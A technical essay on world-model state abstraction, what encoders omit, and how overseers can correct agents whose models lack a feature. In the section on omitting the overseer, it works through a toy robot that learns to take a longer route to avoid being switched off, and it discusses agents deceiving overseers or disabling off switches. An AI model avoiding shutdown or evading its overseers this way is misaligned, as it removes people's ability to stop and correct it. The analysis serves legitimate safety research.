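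A designer can still add the information a particular task needs. Wang and colleagues give the reward predictor extra variables, such as a goal that changes from one episode to the next. Rudolph and colleagues suggest letting the encoder keep training, adding a separate channel for task information, or supplementing the original encoder with a bisimulation encoder trained on the new reward. All of these remedies require access to the clock itself. A model that learns to predict whole observations could keep the clock from the start, but it would also use capacity on the wallpaper.

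## Training one representation on several objectives

Training one representation on several rewards is a compromise between keeping only what one reward needs and predicting whole observations. With each added reward, the representation must distinguish some states that it could otherwise have merged. Training on a few well-chosen rewards can prepare it for many others.

### How an added reward splits the blocks

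Take two rewards and the coarsest bisimulation for each, φ_A and φ_B. An abstraction that is a bisimulation for both rewards can merge states s and t only if

φ_A(s) = φ_A(t) and φ_B(s) = φ_B(t)

The common refinement of the two partitions merges exactly these pairs. For the door-A and door-B rewards, it has four blocks of 12 states, one for each combination of door positions. A third reward might be given for an open door A only when the clock shows one. If the clock moves forward one hour per step, adding this reward increases the refinement to 48 blocks, so the abstraction no longer compresses anything.

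A new reward that these blocks serve takes one number per block and action to specify, so the range of such rewards grows with the number of blocks:

| Training rewards | Blocks | Numbers that specify a reward the blocks serve |
|---|---|---|
| Door A | 2 | 6 |
| Door A and door B | 4 | 12 |
| Door A, door B, and door A at one o'clock | 48 | 144 |

Training on two rewards therefore prepares the robot for more than two tasks. The four blocks also work when the reward is for keeping both doors open, or for keeping exactly one open. In the earlier example with two bits, training on both x XOR y and x separates all four states, so the abstraction also works for a reward for y. Some added rewards create no new distinctions between states; for example, a small penalty for pressing switches leaves the two door-A blocks unchanged.

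With random transitions, the common refinement may still be too coarse for a reward that combines the two objectives. Suppose a gust of wind moves the doors. From state s it leaves both open or both shut, with equal probability, and from state t it leaves exactly one open, each with equal probability. In both cases each door is open with probability one half, so neither the door-A reward nor the door-B reward separates s from t. But a reward for having both doors open has expected value one half after the gust from s and zero from t. The designer would have to keep splitting blocks until they were consistent with the dynamics.

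Training a neural network on several objectives minimizes a weighted sum of their errors, so an encoder with little capacity may represent a feature poorly if only one rare or lightly weighted objective depends on it.

### MuZero on new levels and new tasks

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, by Anand and colleagues, was an early test of how well MuZero's model generalizes. The researchers compared plain MuZero with three versions that each had an extra loss unrelated to reward. One reconstructed the image, another learned to tell which later frames could follow from the current one, and the third predicted its own future latent states.

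One part of the study used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game and then played new ones. On a scale from the lowest score (0) to the highest (1), MuZero averaged 0.50. Adding a reconstruction loss raised this to 0.57, the frame-matching loss to 0.63 and the latent-prediction loss to 0.64. The extra losses helped a great deal when the agents trained on 100 or more levels, but barely helped with 10.

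Anand and colleagues trained a separate image decoder on MuZero's latent states, without letting the decoder change them, to see what information they kept. In one game, MuZero's latent state for the current step held the precise position of the player's character, but its predicted latent states for later steps did not. The version with reconstruction could predict the position several steps ahead. The character's position affects the reward, so reward-based training had failed to preserve information that the original task needed.

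New levels keep roughly the same reward. The other part of the study changed the reward, using Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. The table shows the success rates of agents trained on ten tasks, both on those tasks and on new ones. For the last column, the agents had also trained on the new tasks for 10 million steps.

| Agent | Training tasks | New tasks, no practice | New tasks, after practice |
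|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 85.2% | 6.8% | 80.1% |
| MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% |
| MuZero with image reconstruction | 97.8% | 25.0% | 97.5% |

Training on 45 tasks did not help MuZero with new tasks it had not practiced. It succeeded on 17.7% of attempts, and on 18.5% with reconstruction. MuZero's success on the training tasks was also lower, at 77.2%, so this doesn't show that additional objectives do harm. Pretrained agents learned the new tasks faster than agents that started from scratch, but Anand and colleagues call the transfer weak. Reconstruction did not speed up this learning.

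They suggest that the model may over-represent features that matter to the training tasks, as the refinement argument predicts. They also suggest that the training data covered too little of what the new tasks involve, and that the agent had to discover the new reward by trial and error. The experiment can't separate these causes, because practice on the new tasks retrained the whole agent, including its encoder.

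### A reward that keeps changing

The common refinement assumes that all the rewards shape the encoder together. If one reward replaces another, the loss no longer preserves the distinctions that mattered only for the old one. Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, studied a robot whose reward changes throughout training. The robot observes demonstrations but receives no reward from its designers. Instead, a method called MPAIL2 trains a reward network to score demonstrations high and the robot's own behavior low, so the reward changes as the robot's behavior does.

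MPAIL2 trains its encoder only to predict future latent states. To test this choice, Han and colleagues also trained the encoder on the reward and value losses, scaled so that they had as much influence as the prediction loss. The task was to push a block in simulation, using camera images. In four of five runs, the latent states of the demonstrations collapsed to nearly a single point for part of training, which never happened with the original design. During a collapse, the reward network couldn't distinguish demonstrations from the robot's own behavior, so it gave the robot nothing to learn from. The average number of successes over training was 100, compared with 244 for the original design.

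This collapse is more severe than losing one feature, but it was observed in a single simulated task. The test added the reward and value losses together, so it doesn't show which caused the collapse. A reward learned by contrasting demonstrations with the robot's behavior may also be less stable than one a designer changes occasionally.

The researchers then trained a real robot arm to push a block in one direction and switched the task to pushing it in the opposite direction. The arm that started from its old networks reached its best success rate, 90%, after 60 episodes, while an arm that started from scratch needed 140 episodes to reach 88%. By the end of training, however, the pretrained arm's success rate was 64% and the other's was 80%. On a pick-and-place task, the pretrained arm had a higher best success rate (94% against 53%) and a similar final one (47% against 43%).

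Reusing only the encoder and dynamics model worked about as well as reusing every network, so the reward-free parts probably provided most of the benefit. But both directions need the same information about the block and the arm, so this test, like most of the transfer tests in earlier sections, doesn't involve a feature that was irrelevant to the first task.

### A goal that arrives later

Two theoretical results address how varied the objectives must be before an agent has to keep all the relevant information. Both revisit a theorem from Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." The theorem is weaker than this title suggests. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the proof shows only that the simplest optimal regulator's output depends on nothing but the system's state, so a regulator that copies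 its input would count as a model.

Wentworth's version adds a delay between learning about the world and learning the task:

1. The regulator receives data X about a system whose state is S.
2. It stores a summary M of the data and loses access to the rest.
3. It receives a second input Y, which determines the task.
4. It acts on M and Y alone.

For each task Y, we can group the possible data by which action is best. If an agent is to act optimally on every task using the representation M, then M can merge two data values only if they are in the same group for every task. M must therefore be at least as fine as the common refinement of these groupings.

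Two data values that imply the same probabilities for S have the same best action on every task, so the smallest sufficient M merges them. Wentworth calls a set of tasks sufficiently rich if, whenever two data values imply different probabilities for S, at least one task has a different best action for each. With such a set, and a unique best strategy, the smallest M that permits optimal action satisfies

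M(x) = M(x′) exactly when P(S | x) = P(S | x′)

The summary is then a model of the system in a strong sense, because it contains all the information in the data about S and nothing else.

Richness is a demanding condition. Suppose the robot sees door A through fog, and the door is 70% likely to be open in one case and 80% likely in another. If the only task is to guess the door's position, the best guess is "open" in both cases, so M can merge them. Now add a task in which the robot can bet that the door is open, with a reward of 1 if it is right, −3 if it is wrong and 0 if it doesn't bet. The expected reward from betting is 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2 in the first case and 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 in the second, so the robot should bet only in the second case and M must distinguish the two.

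The theorem applies most directly to a frozen encoder, where X is the observation, M is the latent state, and Y is the reward that the new policy must maximize. Looking at the room again after learning the task doesn't help, because every new observation passes through the same encoder. But if the encoder was trained on only one reward, that reward is the only Y, and the theorem allows the encoder to merge observations that differ only in ways irrelevant to it.

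The theorem's other assumptions also limit what it implies for real agents. An agent that is only nearly optimal can merge the two foggy cases and lose at most 0.2 on the bet. "Everything" covers only what the designer included in S, so if S consists of the two doors, M can drop the clock. The theorem also describes the best possible summary but does not show that training will find it.

### What competence at many goals requires

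Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, drop the requirement that the agent store as little as possible and ask what can be learned from its behavior. Their agent observes the state, receives a goal and chooses an action. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as opening door A and then shutting door B, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent counts as competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

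They prove that the policy of a competent agent determines the environment's transition probabilities. Someone who can only give the agent goals and watch its choices can recover an estimate P̂ of each probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method gives the agent a series of either-or goals. To estimate how often action a in state s leads to state s′, one can ask the agent to repeat the action many times and achieve one of two results, either that s′ follows at most k times or that it follows more than k times. A competent agent aims for the likelier result, so the value of k at which its choice changes shows roughly how often s′ follows. The agent needs no separate component for predicting the world, since its choices already contain this information.

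For an outcome with probability one half and an optimal agent, the bound is 0.1 when n = 51 and 0.05 when n = 201. Rare outcomes are harder to recover. If P is 0.01 and n = 51, the bound is about 0.02, twice the probability, so an agent could treat the outcome as impossible and still be competent. When every action has only one possible outcome, as in the room with two doors, P is always 0 or 1 and the bound is zero for any n above 1.

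Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank with n at about the rate the theorem gives.

The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed dynamics, where the agent observes the full state and can reach any state from any other. *General agents contain world models* does not establish what an agent must learn about variables it can't observe. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses this case.

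The assumption about goals matters most for state abstraction because it requires a competent agent to handle goals about any state. A robot can be perfect at every goal about door A while we learn nothing about door B from its behavior. A robot whose latent state omits door B can't reliably have that door open after the next step, so it isn't competent in the required sense.

The goals must also extend over time. A second theorem shows that an agent can be optimal at every goal it can reach with its first action without revealing anything about the transition probabilities. Training on ten one-step tasks could therefore teach an agent less about its environment than training on a single long task.

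### The cost of keeping everything

If enough varied goals force an agent to keep everything that affects them, a designer could train the model to predict everything from the start. But this takes more capacity and can distract the planner with irrelevant details. A planner that compares predicted futures may prefer one to another because of a moving background, and the VIBES experiments showed how much a video background can lower the return of a model that reconstructs its input.

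Reward-free latent world models avoid part of this cost by predicting the next latent state z instead of pixels. For LeWM, the model that predicted well but earned little reward in the comparison with TD-MPC2, the loss is

‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖² + λ · (anti-collapse term)

The anti-collapse term pushes the latent states in each batch toward a spread-out Gaussian distribution. Without it, the encoder could reduce the prediction error to zero by giving every image the same latent state. The designer supplies an image of the desired result, and a planner searches for actions whose predicted final latent state is closest to that image's latent state. The designer can then change the task by supplying a different goal image.

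*Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) speeds up this approach by predicting each future latent state directly from the current one and the actions in between, so that errors don't build up from step to step. Its planner succeeded on 90.5% of attempts, averaged over four simulated tasks, compared with 85.8% for LeWM. Over seven random seeds, the averages were 85.7% for Fast LeWorldModel and 81.2% for LeWM.

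They also tested what the latent state had kept in a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block. Small networks recovered the positions of the agent and the block almost perfectly, and the block's angle with a correlation of 0.995. A linear readout recovered the angle less well, with a correlation of 0.828, compared with 0.902 for LeWM. A new policy could therefore find the angle in the latent state, but might need more than a linear layer to use it. These tests covered only variables that matter to the pushing task, so they don't show how the model handles details that no goal has needed.

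### Sorting features instead of dropping them

*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) reorganizes the latent state of a world model with 350 million parameters that learned from recordings of 200 tasks. The model's encoder, which learned to reconstruct images without any reward, is frozen. A second network sorts the latent state into four equal groups, according to whether a feature responds to the agent's actions (controllable) and whether it helps predict the reward (reward-relevant). Only the two controllable groups receive the action, and only the two reward-relevant groups predict the reward. All four together must reconstruct the original latent state.

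When the reward is for door A, the representation would ideally keep door B in the group for controllable features that don't affect the reward, and the clock in the group for uncontrollable features that don't affect it. If the reward changed, this sorting would be out of date, but a new reward predictor that reads all four groups could still use the information about door B.

Jha and colleagues tested the model by planning with it, scoring the results on a scale where random actions get 0 and an expert gets 1. On ten tasks from the training data, CausalDreamer scored 0.199 and the original model 0.175. On six variants with a new background, object or maze layout, CausalDreamer scored 0.307 and the original 0.246. The gains came from the new backgrounds and the new object, while CausalDreamer did worse than the original on all three new mazes. In four new environments, neither model did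 meaningfully better than random. The researchers ran no significance tests.

Another experiment changed only the background of two scenes and measured which part of the latent state changed. In CausalDreamer, 79% of the change in one scene and 74% in the other fell into the groups that don't predict reward, compared with 44% and 46% in the corresponding parts of the original latent state. CausalDreamer therefore separates reward information from the rest, but only partly. Training doesn't penalize reward information that ends up in the wrong groups, and the planner's reward predictor takes all four groups as input.

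None of the tests gave the model a new reward in a familiar scene. Such a test would show whether a planner can use features from the reward-irrelevant groups once they become relevant.

### What reward-free models may omit

When a representation is trained without a reward, the other parts of the loss determine what it omits. A reconstruction loss favors whatever covers the most pixels. A lamp that covers 4 by 4 pixels takes up 0.4% of a 64 by 64 image, so a model can ignore it and still have a low average error. To address this, Anand and colleagues added a penalty for the worst-predicted pixel.

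A loss on predicted latent states encourages the encoder to drop whatever is unpredictable, as the maze experiment with DBC suggested, so it could drop a lamp that switches on and off at random. The anti-collapse term doesn't prevent this, because it requires the latent states to be spread out but not to represent the lamp. An encoder also may not use all the capacity it has. In a run on real data, MPAIL2's latent state had 512 numbers but varied along only about a dozen effective dimensions.

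Goal images also restrict which objectives a designer can express. An image of the room with door B open also shows the clock and the wallpaper, and a planner that minimizes distance in latent space may match those too. A reward that depends on how the robot reaches the goal, such as a penalty for each switch press, needs a separate term.

A model can also fail to capture the effects of actions. In *ATM*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied latent world models that predicted accurately but differed in how well they planned. They trained small networks to infer the agent's action from two consecutive latent states. Some networks learned from real transitions, where the encoder produces both states, and others from transitions where the model predicts the second state. The researchers then tested each network on both kinds of transition.

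Because the model receives the action as an input, it can encode the action in its predicted state in a way that real transitions don't. In the room, a predicted state might record that the robot pressed B's switch but not that door B is now open. A network would then infer actions very well from predicted transitions and badly from real ones. Chen and colleagues found models with this kind of mismatch. Across three planning tasks, how easily actions could be inferred from real transitions was a much better indicator of planning success than prediction error was. Using their measures, Chen and colleagues could identify the better of two models 98.8% of the time when the models' success rates differed by more than 5%.

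## Correcting or redirecting an agent whose model omits a feature

No matter how many objectives a designer trains an agent on, someone may later want it to avoid something that none of them involved. An overseer, a person who supervises the agent and can change its reward, must then correct it through a representation that may not include that thing.

### A penalty for breaking a vase

Suppose a delivery robot travels the same corridor repeatedly, and its training reward penalized only travel. On 10% of trips, a vase stands in the direct path. The robot can go straight, which breaks the vase if it is there, or take a detour with a penalty of 1. The encoder gives trips with and without the vase the same latent state.

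The overseer now adds a penalty of 5 for breaking the vase. A reward predictor that reads only the latent state can at best learn the average penalty for going straight, which is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The robot would lose 1 by taking the detour, so it always goes straight and loses 0.5 per trip on average. If the overseer raises the penalty to 20, the average becomes 2. The robot then always takes the detour and loses 1 per trip, although 90% of its detours are unnecessary. A robot that detected the vase would lose 0.1 per trip on average under either penalty, because it would take the detour only when the vase was there.

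The robot always goes straight when the penalty is below 10 and never does when it is above 10. No penalty makes it go around the vase and otherwise go straight. If the vase appeared on 1% of trips, the threshold would be 100. The same merged state causes the robot's responses to both corrections, though an overseer who knew nothing about the encoder might think that the robot was ignoring the first and overreacting to the second. The shortfalls of 0.4 and 0.9 per trip are well within the general bound for rewards that vary inside a block, which gives limits of 5 and 20 here.

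Engineers often add a constraint as a safety filter instead of a penalty. The filter checks each action the planner proposes and substitutes a safe backup action if it predicts harm. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proves that a filter that reads only the latent state and the action has the same problem as a penalty. If the encoder maps a safe state and an unsafe one to the same latent state, the filter treats them alike, however good its classifier is.

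They also measure how overcautious a latent state makes a filter. They sort recorded transitions into cells of similar latent states and actions, and define the overlap as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell and lets no recorded unsafe transition through must refuse every cell that contains one, so it refuses at least that share of the safe transitions. Suppose the robot has recorded 500 trips straight ahead, 50 of which broke the vase, and 500 safe detours. Because the latent state omits the vase, all the straight trips fall into one cell, and the overlap is 450 out of 950 safe trips, or 47%. With an encoder that kept the vase, it would be zero.

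### When the sensors lack the feature

Some features never reach the encoder. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. A safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. The filter prevented overheating in all 20 trials when it used both a color camera and a thermal camera, but failed in 85% of trials with the color camera alone.

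Kim and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the encoded color images to tell safe moments from unsafe ones. Its accuracy was 87%, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each of the two classes, was only 63%. Plain accuracy is misleading when a hazard is rare. In the corridor, a classifier that always answered "no vase" would be right 90% of the time. They estimated that the images removed about 22% of the uncertainty about the safety label.

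They used the thermal camera only during training, so that the world model learned to connect faint visual signs with temperature. The robot became safer, though also more cautious, even when it ran on the color camera alone. This works only if the color images contain some sign of the temperature. A new encoder can recover information that the old one dropped, but only if the sensors captured it, because, as Mootz and colleagues point out, no encoder can separate two states that produce the same observation.

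### What each correction needs

If the robot's camera does show the vase, an overseer has several ways to correct it:

| Correction | What it needs | Does it work if the encoder dropped the vase? |
|---|---|---|
| Refit the reward predictor | Experience labeled with the new penalty | No |
| Replan with the new reward | A correct reward predictor and dynamics model | No |
| Retrain the encoder | Images that show the vase, and retraining of every network that reads the latent state | Yes |
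| Add a second encoder for safety | Images that show the vase, safety labels and a backup action | Yes |
| Teach the feature directly | A person who knows what is missing, and raw data that contain it | Yes |

Retraining the encoder, the obvious remedy, changes the latent state that the other networks depend on. In *Simulation Distillation*, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained a world model in simulation and moved it to real robots, which had to insert a peg, screw in a table leg, and walk over slippery panels and foam. They then updated only the dynamics model, keeping the encoder, reward predictor and value function frozen. With 15 to 30 minutes of real experience, the robots improved steadily and typically scored about twice as high as the best competing method.

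When Levy and colleagues also let the encoder learn, performance collapsed because the frozen reward and value networks were receiving latent states unlike any they had trained on. Suppose, for example, that the old encoder gave 0 for a peg on the table and 1 for a peg in the hole, and the value network learned to score 1 higher. If retraining reverses the two numbers, the planner will choose actions that keep the peg on the table. Letting the value function learn also failed, because training on the small amount of real data made it forget what it had learned in simulation.

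These experiments changed the environment's dynamics and kept the goal, so they don't show how to add a penalty. But they show that an overseer can't repair the encoder in isolation. Even updating only the dynamics model can eventually hurt performance. In *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*, simulated robots with broken wheels, thrusters or tools recovered at first and then got worse again, probably because the model's internal state drifted away from the states the frozen reward predictor was trained on.

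Adding a second encoder avoids this problem because it leaves the planner's networks unchanged. Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of using safety labels on a task where a ball must get past a block that is visible only in the camera images. They trained a classifier on the frozen latent state, added the labels to the world model's training, or trained a separate encoder on the labels alone. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap. Its filter refused the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals.

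Each filter's threshold is set using recorded unsafe actions that the filter was not trained on, so that it accepts a new unsafe action with probability at most δ. For δ = 0.05, this takes at least 19 recordings. The delivery robot would then break a vase on at most 5% of the trips where one stands in its way, or 0.5% of all trips. The guarantee is an average over possible sets of recordings, and it assumes that future hazards resemble the recorded ones. It holds for any encoder, but a filter whose encoder omits the vase would meet it by never letting the robot go straight.

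A filter also leaves the missing feature out of the planner's model, so the planner will keep proposing the direct route and the filter will keep replacing it. This is harmless in a corridor with one vase. On a longer task, the backup actions could leave the robot unable to finish, because its planner can't search for a plan that avoids the hazard.

### Teaching the missing feature

All these corrections assume that the overseer knows which feature the robot's model omits and can label it. A person who pushes a robot's arm away from something hasn't named or labeled the missing feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that starts from such a push.

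Suppose a robot carries a cup of coffee, and its reward is a weighted sum of features such as the distance from the table. When a person pushes the arm, the robot normally treats the push as evidence about the weights. This goes wrong if the robot's model lacks the feature that prompted the push. For example, if a delivery robot's only feature is path length and a person steers it around a vase, the corrected path differs from the planned one in the robot's model only by being longer, so the robot will conclude that the person likes longer paths. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), a review of more than 100 papers, describes the general problem that a robot can learn the wrong reward from a person's feedback if the person judges behavior by features the robot lacks.

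The 2020 method guards against this by asking how well the existing features explain the push. It models the person as choosing a trajectory τ with probability

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β R_θ(τ))

where R_θ is the reward with weights θ. A large β means that the person's choices nearly maximize this reward, and β = 0 means that they are unrelated to it. If the direct path has a reward of 0 and the detour a reward of −1, a person with β = 5 chooses the detour with probability 0.007, and a person with β = 0 chooses it half of the time. A single push toward the detour is therefore about 75 times as likely under β = 0. When the estimate of β falls below a threshold, the robot stops adjusting its weights and asks for help. It can detect that something is missing without any idea of what it is, although a clumsy push would also lower β.

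The person then provides feature traces, which are movements from a state where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, for example, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away. Each state in a trace should have a higher feature value than every later one. The average trace in the experiments had 39 states, which gives 741 ordered pairs. A small neural network learns the feature from these pairs. The robot adds the feature to its reward with a weight of zero, then uses the original push to update that weight.

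The network reads the raw state, 27 numbers that include the positions of the robot's joints and nearby objects, rather than the robot's existing features, so the method can supply information those features lack. With ten traces, the robot learned most of the six features tested. Rewards built this way were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from full demonstrations of the task, regardless of the amount of data. Twelve volunteers who taught features in a simulator did much better than chance and nearly as well as an expert.

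The volunteers knew which feature to teach, most had a technical background, and the raw state was a short list of numbers. The researchers leave image inputs to later work. Some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract to demonstrate by moving an arm.

Later methods require less physical teaching. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot looks for features that vary widely across a person's demonstrations, which suggests that the demonstrations didn't specify them. It then describes these features in words and asks for demonstrations that address them. This improved the learned rewards, but the robot can measure variation only in features it already computes, so it would miss the vase.

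*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a method that lets a person tell the robot what is wrong. When someone says not to spill coffee on a laptop, a language model checks whether the robot's features cover the complaint. If they don't, it writes code for a new one, such as distance from the laptop. It then broadens the feature to cover all electronics and removes features that now seem irrelevant. On a scale from 0 to 1, an earlier method that could only add features scored 1 in tests where adding was enough, but 0.59 in tests where the robot had to broaden a feature. The language model can supply a concept such as a vase, but the code must still find the vase in the robot's data. Removing features can also recreate the original problem, since a feature that seems irrelevant to one complaint may matter to the next.

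Bobu, Peng and colleagues propose a score for how well a robot's representation φ_R matches a person's representation φ_H:

−min over F of Σ ‖F φ_R − φ_H‖² − λ · (size of φ_R)

The first term measures how accurately a linear function F can recover the person's features from the robot's, and the second discourages the robot from keeping more than it needs. In the corridor example, if the robot's representation omits the vase, its best guess at "vase present" is 0.1 on every trip, and the average squared error is only 0.09. Omitting a feature that is present on 1% of trips would add about 0.01. The score does not depend on how serious a mistake is, so a representation can score well while omitting a rare feature that the overseer cares about a great deal.

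### Proposals that assume the feature is there

Some proposals for controlling advanced AI systems depend on the system already representing what its overseers care about. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth suggests that researchers could align a trained system if they could read its internals well enough. They would find its concept for the intended target, such as "what the user wants," and the general-purpose search process it uses to make plans, then connect the search to the concept.

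Wentworth assumes that the system has a concept for the target and that it contains a search process that can pursue different goals. The robot in the corridor meets only the second assumption. Its planner will optimize any reward defined on its latent states, but no latent state means "vase in the way." Wentworth expects that researchers would have to express the target in the system's own concepts rather than find it ready-made, and that some targets will be easier to express than others. This helps if the target is a combination of things that the system distinguishes, but not if the target depends on a difference between two situations that the system has merged, because any combination of its concepts has the same value in both.

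Commenters on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* mostly disputed the second assumption. One argued that the heuristics that speed up a search are specific to its goal, so researchers would have to change them along with the goal. Wentworth replied that a general search process can generate heuristics for new goals. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is a useful guide to any destination. Another commenter said that the chess program Stockfish searches quickly because its heuristics estimate whether a move will help it win. If its goal became having as many pawns as possible, those heuristics and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. The tests of MuZero give this objection some support, because its search did badly without a policy network that fitted the old task. So even an agent that represents the vase may need to relearn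 how to plan around it.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a second proposal, that AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee of safety. This requires a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification according to the model. Because the model could omit something important, the paper requires it to describe the world in enough detail to express the specification and to cover every effect relevant to the specification, if possible by erring on the side of caution.

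What happens in the corridor depends on how the model treats the merged states:

- A model that contains no vases at all predicts that going straight breaks nothing. The verifier can then prove that the robot is safe, and the robot will break a vase on one trip in ten.
- A cautious model allows for the possibility of a vase on every trip. The verifier then rejects every direct trip, and the robot always takes the detour, as it did with the penalty of 20.
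- A model that includes the vase lets the verifier approve going straight when the path is clear.

Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to discount a guarantee when the model may be wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a proof that the system meets its specification holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the model that omits vases is wrong on 10% of trips, this lower bound falls to 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 over ten trips. But making this correction requires knowing how often the model is wrong, which here requires knowing about the vases.

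Their requirement ties the model to a particular specification, so a new safety rule may need a more detailed model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes to make this manageable with learned models whose abstraction error researchers can measure. But the measurement must cover the new rule, because an abstraction that ignores the vase has no error under the original travel-cost reward.

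### When leaving something out limits harm

A missing feature can also make an agent safer. An agent that does not represent its overseers or its off switch cannot plan to deceive the overseers or disable the switch. A designer might therefore prefer an agent that knows as little as possible about the people who control it.

This argument is right about plans that depend on the feature, but an agent can learn to avoid interruption without representing its cause. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for each delivery. On the short route, an overseer is present on 20% of trips and switches the robot off, so it gets nothing. A longer route reduces the reward by 1 and keeps the robot out of the overseer's reach. If the robot's latent state contains no information about the overseer, it learns only the average value of each route, which is 0.8 × 10 = 8 for the short route and 9 for the long one.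 The robot therefore learns to take the long route every time, and the overseer can no longer stop it.

A robot that detected the overseer would do better still, earning 9.8 on average by taking the long route only when the overseer was there. Omitting the overseer from the robot's model therefore prevents this selective evasion, which would be harder to notice, but not evasion in general. But if the designers leave interrupted trips out of the training data, the short route appears to be worth 10, and a robot that can't detect the overseer has no reason to avoid it.

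An encoder trained on the reward is also unlikely to omit the off switch by accident in the cases that matter most. If being switched off reduces the agent's reward, the switch is a causal ancestor of the reward, and bisimulation will generally keep it. Methods that keep whatever the agent can influence will also keep the switch if the agent can block or break it. A designer who wants to omit the switch would have to work against the training objective and then show that the encoding contains no information about it. A probe's failure to find that information would be only weak evidence that it is absent.

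Whether omission helps depends on the circumstances:

| Circumstance | Effect of leaving out the overseer and the switch |
|---|---|
| Training contains no interruptions, or excludes interrupted trips | The agent has no way to plan around the switch and no incentive to avoid it |
| Interruptions cost reward during training | The agent can still learn to avoid them on average |
| The agent remembers past observations or rewards | It may work out when interruptions are likely |
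| The overseer wants the agent to keep the switch clear | A penalty works only on average, as with the vase |

The last row is the main drawback of omission. If overseers control an agent entirely from outside, by cutting its power or replacing it, they gain little if it knows about them. If they want the agent to cooperate, for example by stepping away from the switch or waiting for approval, it has to represent them. Omission therefore suits an agent with one narrow, fixed job better than one that people expect to redirect. It is also harder to maintain in a general agent, since the theorem on general agents implies that an agent needs information about how the switch behaves to be competent at goals involving it.

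Wentworth also argues, in defense of retargeting, that a system that fails the two assumptions might not be very dangerous. For example, a system without general-purpose search would be a poor planner. This reassurance does not apply to a system that searches well but lacks the concept its overseers care about, such as the delivery robot, which breaks vases because it plans competently.

### Agents built on pretrained models

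The encoders in these examples learned mainly from the agent's own task. A large language model first learns to predict text on almost every subject, and developers often fine-tune it with reinforcement learning afterwards. The reward therefore does not affect which features the model learns at first, but fine-tuning could still remove some of them. Fine-tuning could also leave a feature intact but make the model stop using it, in which case a later reward could probably get the model to use it again with little training.

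Two studies from 2026 compare language models before and after fine-tuning by breaking their internal activity into many features, each of which responds to a recognizable kind of content. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) does this jointly for the original model and a fine-tuned one to show which features they share and which belong to only one. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked examples, created many new features and suppressed or abandoned a considerable share of the original ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers, produced few features unique to either model and left much of the original structure in place.

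*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tests whether the gains from reinforcement learning depend on anything new. The researchers identified features connected with its effect and strengthened them in the original model. This recovered about 80% of the improvement, which suggests that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities the model already has.

Both results suggest that reinforcement learning changes how a language model uses its features more than which features it has. If so, an overseer who adds a penalty to a fine-tuned language model is less likely to face the vase problem than one who corrects a small agent trained from scratch. But the evidence is indirect, because the 80% figure covers features that the reward made useful, whereas the overseer is concerned with features that it made irrelevant. A feature that survives in such a comparison may also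 no longer influence what the model does.

A direct test would be to fine-tune a model on one reward, then on a second reward that depends on a feature irrelevant to the first. If the model learned the second task about as fast as a copy fine-tuned only on the second, the first round of training probably left the feature in usable form. Neither study runs this test or examines video models, which matter more for robots.

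Pretraining also cannot supply information that the sensors don't capture. Kim and colleagues tested a world model, based on a design that uses a pretrained image encoder, on a robot that tips an opaque bottle that may contain rice. With camera images alone, the model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor added, it made that mistake only once.
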